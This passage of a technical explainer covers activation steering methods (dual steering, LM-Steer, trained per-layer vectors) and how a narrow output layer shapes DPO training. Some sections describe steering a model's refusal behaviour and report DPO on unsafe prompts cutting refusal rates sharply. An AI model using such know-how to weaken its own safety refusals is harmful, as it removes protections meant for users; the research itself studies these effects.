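where m is the total probability of the pairs before steering. If the probe is exact, all states with the same score have the same proportion within pairs, so the first part is the same for all of them. The state with the smallest total divergence then also has the smallest off-target divergence.

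Ordinary addition minimizes the reverse divergence, Σ p′(v) log(p′(v) / p(v)), among distributions whose average token vector extends equally far along the added vector. In the reverse divergence, m is the probability of the pairs after steering, so moving probability out of the pairs reduces the first part, which is why probability leaks to unrelated tokens such as "Thanks".

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the probability of the concept must depend on h only through g · h, for all hidden states, including those that don't occur in ordinary text. Second, the odds between the two tokens must be the same for every pair. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second assumption holds exactly when the difference between the two token vectors has the same dot product with h for every pair, so it can hold at one hidden state and fail at another.

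Both assumptions hold everywhere if all the pairs have the same difference vector, so that any two pairs form a parallelogram. This geometry prevents a model from making "king" and "woman" the two most likely words, but it also makes it easy to steer cleanly from male to female words. With a single pair, as in the email example, both assumptions hold automatically.

The smallest possible off-target change can be greater than zero. In the example, dual steering keeps the total probability of "Thanks" and "Welcome" constant but reverses their order. The vectors for "Thanks" and "Welcome" differ by (1, 0) and those for "Hi" and "Hello" by (2, 0), so W fixes the odds of "Hi" against "Hello" at the square of the odds of "Thanks" against "Welcome".

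### The edge of the convex hull and the algorithm

The average token vector is a weighted average of token vectors, so it always lies inside their convex hull, and dual steering cannot move it outside. In the example, the average can move right until its first coordinate is almost 1.06. At 1.06, "Hi" would have a probability of 94.3%, "Thanks" 5.7% and the other two words zero. A finite hidden state can approach these probabilities but never reach them.

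To stay inside the hull, Park and colleagues take many small steps. A small change Δh moves the average token vector by about C Δh, where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the current probabilities. Each step should therefore satisfy

C Δh = ε g

with a small ε. This equation often has no usable solution. If the model gives nearly all the probability to "father" and "uncle", for instance, C contains almost no variation between male and female words, and no small Δh can move the average in that direction.

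The algorithm therefore solves (C + αI) Δh = g, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small number (0.005 in the experiments). It rescales the solution to a fixed length, adds it to h, computes the new C and repeats. α makes little difference when the likely tokens vary enough along g. Otherwise, the algorithm first spreads probability over more tokens until there is enough variation to continue.

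Calculating C exactly takes a lot of compute with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so the researchers use only the 20,000 most likely ones. They also solve the equation approximately, with 20 iterations of a standard method that doesn't store the whole matrix.

C depends on the current probabilities, so dual steering produces a different δ in each context, even though g is always the same. It therefore does not multiply the odds by the same factor in every context. Dual steering requires a series of such calculations for every token the model generates.

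### Tests of dual steering

Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with concepts such as changing verbs to the third person or the past tense, or English words to French. They used over 300 pairs of tokens. They took contexts from web text, selecting those where the three most likely tokens all belonged to the same side of the pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability.

In the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build ...", adding the probe vector for the third person gave substantial probability to "to" while shifting probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering made the same shift directly.

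The other model was MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with pictures and uses a softmax over a set of pictures instead of tokens. The researchers steered the caption "a photo of one cat" from cats to dogs. With ordinary addition, the top result at intermediate strengths was a picture of a cat and a dog together, while dual steering moved probability from pictures of cats to the matching pictures of dogs.

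At the same probability of the concept, dual steering generally did better on the total probability of the pairs, the off-target divergence and changes in the ranking of off-target items, though the gap was not always large. If nearly all the probability is already on the pairs and g favors the target tokens over the unrelated ones, there is little leakage to prevent. This was often the case when g was the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of contexts, which is how many developers compute steering vectors. Rankings of unrelated tokens could still change considerably.

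The assumption of an exact probe did not hold in these tests. At the same probe score, the concept was usually less likely after dual steering than in natural contexts, so its probability depends on more than g · h. The theorem alone therefore does not establish that dual steering works better in practice, and the measurements are needed as evidence. They cover concepts expressed in a single next token, in contexts chosen because the concept already dominated the prediction. They do not show how well the method works for behavior such as refusal or flattery, which can begin with many different words. Wang and colleagues have extended the idea to vectors added at earlier layers, again testing it on verb forms.

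### LM-Steer: a shift that depends on the hidden state

Dual steering recomputes δ for each context with an algorithm. LM-Steer, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a simple rule for it. The method appears to change the output layer, because it replaces every token vector w_v with w_v + εMw_v, where M is a learned d × d matrix and ε sets the strength. But the new logit is

(w_v + εMw_v) · h = w_v · (h + εMᵀh)

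so the method has the same effect as leaving W alone and adding δ(h) = εMᵀh to the hidden state. The researchers' own code does it this way because it is faster.

Since LM-Steer produces another hidden state that is multiplied by the same W, it cannot produce any distribution that the model could not produce before, and all fixed relations between probabilities remain. However, it allows δ to vary with h. Suppose that g · h is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and that r is a vector that makes refusals more likely. Some matrix M gives δ(h) = (g · h) r, which adds r only when the request is harmful. This requires the final hidden state to still encode linearly whether the request is harmful when the model is about to write its first word.

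Han and colleagues also prove that LM-Steer can turn any distribution over texts of limited length into any other. However, in their proof they choose the hidden states, the token vectors and M freely, with a width as large as the number of possible partial texts. They also use w_v · h as the probability itself, without a softmax. The result therefore implies little about a trained model with a fixed W and a few thousand dimensions.

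Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they mostly used GPT-2 and continuations of at most 20 tokens. They did include a useful comparison with a learned fixed bias for each token, which can do anything a fixed steering vector can. In a test of reducing toxic language, the researchers generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with an automatic classifier from 0 to 1:

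| Method | Parameters in the model | Average of the highest score per prompt | Probability of a score above 0.5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 117 million | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning) | 762 million | 0.365 | 21.0% | 21.1 |
| DExperts (guidance by two other models) | 762 million | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Fixed bias per token | 762 million | 0.270 | 15.4% | 18.3 |
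| LM-Steer | 762 million | 0.249 | 8.9% | 28.3 |

LM-Steer produced the least toxic text, but the fixed bias came fairly close on toxicity and had better perplexity, so the two methods may be at different points of the same trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. LM-Steer's effect was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Raters judged its text less toxic than GPT-2's in 24.5% of comparisons and more toxic in 19.0%, and the rest were ties.

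The difference was clearer when steering had to work against the prompt. LM-Steer made 41% of continuations positive after negative prompts and 45% negative after positive prompts, compared with 26% in both cases for the fixed bias. These results are consistent with the right correction depending on the context, but LM-Steer also had more learned parameters, about 1.6 million compared with one per token for the bias. The researchers consider the method suited to changes of wording and not to tasks that require logical reasoning.

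### Adding the vector before the final normalization

The fixed multipliers apply only if δ is added after the final normalization. Most steering methods add it earlier. Even if δ is added just before the final normalization, that normalization makes its effect depend on the context.

Let z be the state just before the final normalization. With root-mean-square normalization, h = Gz / r, where r is the root mean square of the coordinates of z and G is the diagonal matrix of the learned scaling factors. Adding δ to z gives

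h′ = s h + (s / r) Gδ, where s = |z| / |z + δ|

The added vector thus multiplies the old hidden state by s, which is equivalent to changing the temperature, and adds a shift whose size depends on the length of z.

For example, suppose δ is 10 units long and at right angles to z. In a context where z is 20 units long, s is 0.89, and the old logits shrink as if the temperature had risen from 1 to 1.12. In a context where z is 40 units long, s is 0.97, and the shift is only 54% as large. If the shift multiplies the odds between two tokens by 55 in the first context, it multiplies them by only about 9 in the second.

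As the vector grows very long, h′ approaches the normalized version of δ, because z becomes negligible in comparison, whereas without normalization the token with the largest multiplier eventually takes all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, with normalization, the logits then no longer depend on the prompt, wherever in the network one adds the vector. In their experiments, which mostly steered a middle layer, cross-entropy accordingly rose and then leveled off. A very strong vector for joy gave high probability to words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

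## Changes at the last layer compared with changes at earlier layers

A vector added after the final normalization multiplies the odds between two tokens by the same factor in every context. A vector added at an earlier layer first passes through the remaining layers. These are nonlinear, so the resulting shift in the final hidden state and its effect on the odds vary with context.

The shifted state still goes through the same W, so all of W's limits still apply. Changing an earlier layer affects only the contexts in which the model produces each reachable distribution. That is enough for much of what developers want. For example, a model that answers some requests and refuses others can already produce both kinds of opening, and developers need to get it to produce the right one in each context.

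### How a fixed vector can have a selective effect

In the earlier example of a model that opens its refusals with "Sorry", a last-layer vector that raised the refusal rate on a harmful request from 10% to 90% also raised it on a harmless one from 0.1% to 7.5%. A nonlinear layer can prevent this side effect. Suppose a number g in a middle layer measures how harmful a request looks, and is 0.9 for the harmful request and 0.1 for the harmless one. A unit in a later layer outputs g − 1 if that is positive and zero otherwise. It raises the logit of "Sorry" relative to that of "Sure" by 11 times its output.

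Without steering, the output is zero for both requests. A vector that adds 0.5 to g in every context raises it to 1.4 for the harmful request and 0.6 for the harmless one. The output is then 0.4 for the harmful request and still zero for the harmless one. An output of 0.4 multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(4.4), or about 81. The refusal rate becomes 90% for the harmful request and 0.1% for the harmless one. This result depends on the vector's strength, because adding 1 to g would take both requests past the threshold.

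Experiments on personas show a similar effect in a real model. Researchers ask the model whether it would say various statements. The answer that fits a persona, such as a psychopath, is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. A last-layer vector that favors "Yes" does so for every statement, so it makes the fitting answer more likely for only half of them. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) instead added vectors to intermediate representations, which made the fitting answer more likely whether it was "Yes" or "No".

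Bigelow and colleagues propose that the vector adds a constant to the log-odds of the persona, and that examples in the prompt also add to it. A formula based on this predicted the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also explains why behavior can flip suddenly. A vector that multiplies the odds by 20 raises the probability of a persona from 0.1% to only 2%, but if examples in the prompt have already raised it to 20%, the same vector raises it to 83%.

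A change to the final hidden state affects only the prediction at its own position, so it can influence the rest of the response only through the token that the system picks. A change at an earlier layer can also affect later positions through attention, the operation that carries information between positions in the text. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors called values, computed from that position and the ones before it, so the change alters the values that later positions use. A developer can therefore steer a response by changing earlier-layer hidden states in the prompt, before the model writes anything.

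This route can carry most of the effect of fine-tuning. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found this in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* using LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds a small learned correction to each weight matrix. On six tasks, 18 models kept 83% of the gain in accuracy when the corrections were active only for the prompt, and 12% when they were active only for the answer. The model predicts the first token of the answer at the last token of the prompt, so if answers are short, part of the 83% may come from that position alone.

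### One trained vector at a time

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) measured how the benefit of a trained vector depends on its layer. They froze all the weights of two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama3.1-8B-It (32 layers), and trained a single vector at the output of one layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They repeated this for every layer and compared the results with training vectors at all layers together and with training all the weights. The table gives each method's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, sampling at temperature 1, and the share of the gap between the unchanged and fully trained models that it closed.

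| | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: gap closed | Llama: accuracy | Llama: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 14.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 51% | 14.7% | 20% |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9% | 77% | 20.1% | 57% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% | 87% | 24.7% | 88% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 97% | 25.8% | 96% |
| Full training | 43.8% | 100% | 26.4% | 100% |

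The best single layer was the seventeenth in Qwen and the tenth in Llama. Accuracy did not rise steadily with distance from the output. It was only about 21% at two of Qwen's later layers, because the normalization step at the start of a subsequent layer weakened the vector. Inserting the vector just after that step solved the problem.

Greedy decoding closes part of the gap without any vector. It raises the accuracy of the unchanged models to 24.8% for Qwen and 21.5% for Llama, because sampling at a temperature of 1 often picks a poor token. Adding the last-layer vector under greedy decoding raises Qwen further, to 38.7%, but leaves Llama almost unchanged at 21.6%. The vector's small gain for Llama under sampling may therefore come mostly from making the choice of tokens less random.

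In Qwen, the last-layer vector mainly changed how the response began. It was more similar to the vector for "To" than to any other token vector in W, with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Sinii and colleagues added it at every step, but it raised the probability of "To" mostly at the first one, where "To" was already plausible. When they removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead, the unchanged backbone's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

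Llama's last-layer vector was less similar to any one token, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.12, and favored variants of "Step" and "final". Appending "Step" to the prompt also helped. With greedy decoding, it helped more than the vector did, plausibly because the vector keeps changing the probabilities after the first token, when it is no longer needed.

The trained vectors partly carry over to related models. Vectors from the base version of Llama3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave the base version only 28%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B worse.

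### Which parts of the network carry the effect

Each transformer layer applies attention and then an MLP, a small nonlinear network that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state. A vector added at the penultimate layer passes through one attention step and one MLP before it reaches the output layer, so its effect is simple enough to trace. Sinii and colleagues inserted the trained vector at different points in the last layer. When they added it after the whole layer, it did about as well as a vector trained at that point. When they added it between attention and the MLP, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.

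New vectors trained for the point between attention and the MLP reached 38.8% in Qwen and 19.9% in Llama, about as good as the penultimate-layer vectors or slightly better. A single MLP between the vector and the output layer thus adds about 9 points in Qwen and 5 in Llama. In Qwen, the vector still made "To" more likely at the start, but it also made the model more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", and to start a new line or a comment in Python code instead of continuing a sentence.

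Attention contributes little here because the weights in its average add up to one. Adding the same vector to the values at every position therefore adds that vector to the average, whatever the weights are. The effect on the average can differ between contexts only if the vector also changes the weights, or if an earlier MLP has already made the change vary between positions.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that attention weights also matter little when a vector makes a model refuse or comply. They added vectors at middle layers of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and traced the effect through the connections between components. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. The most important ones led into attention values, MLPs and the output layer, and almost none led into the parts that set the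 attention weights. Freezing all attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced the success of steering by only 8.83%. Vectors obtained by different methods worked through largely the same connections, even though the vectors were not very similar.

The more layers a vector passes through, the more its effect varies with context. Sinii and colleagues found that when a vector was inserted at Qwen's penultimate layer, the shift at the last layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the mean shift over all contexts. For a vector inserted halfway up, the similarity was 0.71. The mean shifts from different earlier layers had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the vector trained at the last layer. Training at the last layer could have produced the same mean shift but did not, which suggests that the mean shift is of limited use without the part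 that varies with context.

### Vectors at every layer compared with fine-tuning

Adding one vector to each layer gives a developer many more numbers to adjust than a single vector does, but still far fewer than fine-tuning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, were the first in this line of work to show how closely vectors at each layer can match fine-tuning. They trained both on the same mathematics problems, school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder problems from MATH, again with a reward for correct answers.

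| Model | GSM8K: unchanged | GSM8K: vectors | GSM8K: full training | MATH: unchanged | MATH: vectors | MATH: full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-It | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

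The scores near 1% probably reflect formatting as much as ability, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box in the required notation. The vectors fell 5 to 7 points short of full training in five of the eight comparisons, matched it or came within 2 points in two, and beat it in one. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, but for Llama3.1-8B it was still 2 to 3 points behind full training, although the paper states that LoRA always closes the gap.

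Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 17 tasks in reasoning, knowledge and text classification. Average accuracy across their 18 models was 62.0% before training, 74.6% with one trained vector per layer and 74.5% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning reached 71.8% under the same procedure. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors contain about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA corrections contain 9.2 million.

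They conclude that the original models already contain the abilities for these tasks and need only a constant push to use them. To support this, they split the change that LoRA makes at each weight matrix into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. The average alone preserved 85% of the gain on the 17 tasks. However, the remainder alone preserved 61%, and as much as 84% when they removed the average in a different way. Either part is therefore enough for most of the gain, so the constant push is hardly necessary.

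The average preserved less of the gain (74%) when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher or a table that assigns each word another word. Even so, vectors trained directly on such a rule did as well as LoRA. The original model cannot have contained the table, so trained vectors at every layer must be able to store some new information, which the existing layers then use.

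Steering has done less well in tests over many concepts. The standard test is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which uses lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A method has to make a model bring a given concept into its responses to ordinary instructions. Another language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction scores badly.

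When Wu and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and most steering methods did worse than both. But those steering methods changed the hidden states at only one layer, and many used a simply calculated vector, such as the difference between average hidden states. The only steering method competitive with fine-tuning used a trained vector whose strength depends on the text.

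The amount of training data matters too. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares LoRA with a method that steers the queries, one of the two inputs to the attention weights, in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. With the small sets of contrasting examples typical of steering, the steered model scored much higher than the LoRA-tuned model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

### Why some behaviors are hard to steer

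The layers that let a vector have a selective effect can also make that effect unreliable. A vector added at an earlier layer may work as intended on most prompts, have almost no effect on others and have the opposite effect on a few.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why this happens more with some behaviors than others. The thesis covers 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behavior and personality. To get a steering vector for each set, Braun took the difference between Llama 2-7B-Chat's hidden states for the answer that shows the behavior and the one that does not, then averaged the differences across the set's questions.

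Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, and also when the hidden states for the two kinds of answer were well separated along that direction. Developers can measure both before any steering to predict which behaviors will be hard to steer reliably. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors in clearly different directions, but these worked about equally well, and largely on the same behaviors.

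Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behavior. The results fit this explanation, but they are correlations from one older model. Low agreement between the differences could also mean that a set of questions mixes several behaviors, each with its own direction. In that case a developer could use several vectors, while a truly nonlinear representation would require a correction that depends on the hidden state.

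### Getting the right answer by another route

A steering vector can produce the intended answer without restoring the computation that normally leads to it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first built a case in which an edit does change the computation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves between eight states and write down each state on the way. Then they edited the hidden state at the token for the current state so that it encoded a different one of the eight, without changing the text.

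The model's next step followed from the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers also changed the next move, the result changed to match. Later layers therefore used the edited value as the current state, rather than just producing a different answer.

They then tested ordinary steering vectors on two language tasks, forming the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. The prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer showed the task. As a reference, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one from a prompt with correct examples, at one layer and all later ones. This raised the log-odds of the right answer, and the table shows how much of that gain each change produced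 when made only at the first of these layers.

| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' hidden states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. It therefore did not work by recreating the state that correct examples produce at that layer. In Qwen, three other vectors scaled to the same length worked slightly better. Two came from the differences between the hidden states for correct and shuffled prompts, and one was the steering vector for another task. A random vector of that length did much less. When the researchers assigned new labels to the answers, the unsteered models followed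 the new labels, but part of the vector's effect remained tied to the old ones. That part acted like a bias toward particular words, which a last-layer vector also provides.

These tests cover one task and one layer per model, and they change only the last position of the prompt. Shih and colleagues had selected that layer because steering worked well there. Given the correct prompt, the model may store the task at other positions or build it up over several layers. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same hidden states as steering, so making a model misbehave by steering does not show that a prompt could do it.

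### Counting errors and the direction of the answer

Sometimes the hidden state contains the right answer, but in a direction that has almost no effect on the relevant logits. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found this when asking Qwen3-8B how many times something, such as a cat, appears in a passage. A linear probe recovered the count from the hidden states almost perfectly, but the model answered correctly only 7.2% of the time. When it had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

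The direction in which the count varies was nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the digit tokens in W. Their cosine similarity was at most 0.032, about as expected for random directions. Moving the hidden state along that direction therefore hardly changes the digits' logits. Garcia attributes this to training, which pulls the vector for "3" toward the average hidden state in contexts where "3" comes next. Most of those contexts are dates, numbered lists and the like, so they hardly pull the vector toward the direction of the count.

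The width of the hidden state is not the obstacle. Suppose that one coordinate of h is the count c and another is always 1. If the digit k has the vector (2k, −k²), its logit is

2kc − k² = c² − (k − c)²

which is highest when k equals c. Two coordinates are enough for W to pick the right digit every time.

One can fix the mismatch by changing either W or the direction of the count in the hidden state. Garcia tried both:

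| Change | Numbers trained | Correct when choosing among digits | Correct in free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| New vectors for nine digits in W | 36,864 | 60.7% | 0% |
| LoRA on two of the attention matrices in each layer | 7.67 million | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The new digit vectors made the digits much easier to distinguish, but other tokens still scored higher when the model could output any token. The LoRA corrections left W unchanged and improved the correct digit's median rank among all tokens at the last layer from about 55,000 to 1. The distributions the model needed were already reachable with W, and the change in the backbone made the model produce them in the right contexts.

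Other researchers disagree about which part of the model causes the errors. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, attribute them to W. They found the same mismatch in single-digit counting and report that correcting W, with about 0.001% of a model's parameters, restored accuracy by up to 80% across six models without harming general abilities. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) instead describes counting errors as a failure to route information correctly inside the network. Garcia's results in free generation favor changing the backbone. They also show that retraining the digit vectors can do harm. On addition problems, it reduced how often the model gave the right digit from 88.7% to 56.0%.

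## What a narrow output layer does to training

A language model learns by small steps that each lower its loss, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction of each step. If the next token in the training text is y, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where p is the list of the model's V probabilities and e_y is a list with a one for y and zeros elsewhere. Following it raises the logit of y and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The backbone never receives these V numbers. It receives the gradient with respect to h, which has only d:

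Wᵀ(p − e_y) = w̄ − w_y

Training therefore moves h toward the vector of the correct token and away from the average token vector w̄. A step of size η in h then changes the logits by

η WWᵀ(e_y − p)

WWᵀ has rank at most d, so it cannot equal the identity matrix, which has rank V and would move each logit according to its own gradient alone. The entry of WWᵀ for tokens u and v is w_u · w_v, so raising the logit of v also moves the logit of u unless the two vectors are at right angles. Training therefore moves the probabilities of related tokens together, and some combinations of logit changes do not reach the backbone.

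### Preferring one token over another

Developers often train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, lowers its loss by widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred response y⁺ and the dispreferred response y⁻. The gap can widen when both log-probabilities fall, as long as that of y⁻ falls more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of y⁺.

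When each response is a single token, the gap is (w₊ − w₋) · h plus a constant, where w₊ and w₋ are the two tokens' vectors. Its gradient with respect to h is w₊ − w₋, so training pushes h in the same direction as a steering vector made from that difference, with the same side effects on other tokens. Suppose that d = 2 and that "No" has the vector (1, 2), "Never" (0, 3) and "Yes" (2, −2). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h along (1, −1). Starting from h = (2.5, 1.5), with W fixed, the probabilities change as follows:

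| Distance moved, in multiples of (1, −1) | No | Never | Yes | No divided by Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5% | 26.3% | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 75.3% | 16.8% | 7.9% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 18.1% | 0.9% | 81.0% | 20.1 |

The loss falls throughout training because the probability of "No" keeps rising relative to that of "Never". But the vector for "Yes" extends furthest along (1, −1), so "Yes" ends up with most of the probability.

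Real training usually changes W too. In a simplified model that treats h as a set of free numbers, Razin and colleagues show that log p(y⁺) changes at a rate proportional to

(w₊ − w̄) · (w₊ − w₋) + (1 − p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)) |h|²

The first term comes from changing h and the second from changing W. The second is never negative, so changing W alone cannot lower the preferred token's probability. Displacement in this setting comes entirely from changes to h that pass through W.

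If all token vectors had the same length and were at right angles to one another, the first term could not be negative either. That arrangement needs at least V dimensions, and a narrow W has fewer. But the width does not determine which tokens overlap. "No" and "Never" could easily be almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. If their vectors overlap, it is mainly because training gives similar vectors to words with similar uses.

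### Experiments with one prompt

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it would make a certain statement. They briefly fine-tuned three models to give one-word answers, then trained each with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs in which the loss fell steadily.

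| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Rising tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% to 27% | None |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 77% | None |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | None |
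| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Much of the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred token, such as the same word in lowercase or with a space in front. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some probability also went to words with a different or opposite meaning. In every case, the part of w₊ − w₋ perpendicular to w₊ was longer than the part along w₊, so unrelated tokens could gain substantial probability.

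These falls are measured from a peak, and many were temporary. In four of the six cases, the preferred token was more likely after 100 steps than before training. In Gemma-2B, "No" gained 84 percentage points overall. The rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also brief. It had gained 40 points by step 5, but by step 25 the token with the biggest gain was "no" with a space in front, up 90 points. Whether training left the model much more likely to say yes therefore depended on when it stopped.

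### Longer responses and similar hidden states

Each token in a longer response has its own context and hidden state, and training in one context affects others. Training that raises the logit of token u in a context with hidden state h adds a multiple of h to u's output vector, w_u. This changes the logit of u in another context, with hidden state h′, in proportion to h · h′. If a preferred and a dispreferred response have similar hidden states, training to make the dispreferred one less likely can therefore also make the preferred one less likely.

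Razin and colleagues turned this into a score for each pair of responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − |S⁺|²

Here S⁺ is the sum of the final hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred one. A higher score predicts more displacement. The exact theory multiplies each product of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets every coefficient to 1, even though up to three in ten were negative in the models and datasets tested.

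The simplification works well in practice. The researchers ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement perfectly, and preferred responses in low-scoring pairs gained probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted displacement.

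The score contains no token vectors, so its success is evidence about similar contexts, not about the width of W. W couples the tokens within a single context, but the coupling between contexts comes from similar hidden states and would occur even with an output layer as wide as the vocabulary, provided those states were still similar. The shared weights of a real backbone also couple similar contexts, an effect the simplified theory leaves out.

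### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The same effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two responses to several hundred unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behavior. Another model labeled the responses as refusals or non-refusals, and refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. Training on these preferences should have increased refusals, but on the training prompts the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

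For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On these prompts, training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a slightly better one, much as it lowered "Never" in favor of "No", and some of that probability went to compliance. Training only on pairs of non-refusals had the same effect.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores solved the problem. The researchers adjusted for length because longer dispreferred responses tend to have higher scores. Refusal rates rose more than when they kept all pairs and added a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. The 5% is only about 18 pairs, which would fit in a single training step at the stated batch size, so less training may explain part of the result. Training on pairs of one refusal and one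 non-refusal, written by other models and labeled by people, also avoided displacement and required no scores, though it used a lower learning rate for both models.

### The contribution of the softmax itself

Lowering an unlikely token can also take probability from plausible ones even when W doesn't constrain the logits. Suppose the logits can move independently, four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers its logit by almost 1 and raises the others by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.099, in proportion to their probabilities. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 79.9%, 13.9%, 6.2% and 0.02%. The second token has lost about six percentage points, although the last token started with a probability of only 0.1%.

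*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect and reproduces it in logistic regression with several classes, so it does not require a narrow output layer or even a language model. *SPS* (2026) derives the same concentration on the most likely response in reinforcement learning and attributes it to the softmax's normalization. The effect can't arise at the token where a preferred and a dispreferred response first differ, because the two gradients share the same p, which cancels. After that token, the contexts differ, so training pushes the dispreferred tokens down on their own.

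Similar problems appear in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that the updates that make wrong answers less likely often cause correct answers to gain very little probability or even lose some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use search tools and finds that the problem is worse when wrong answers already have low probability or have hidden states similar to those of correct answers. The first condition matches the squeezing effect, and the second matches what the CHES score measures.

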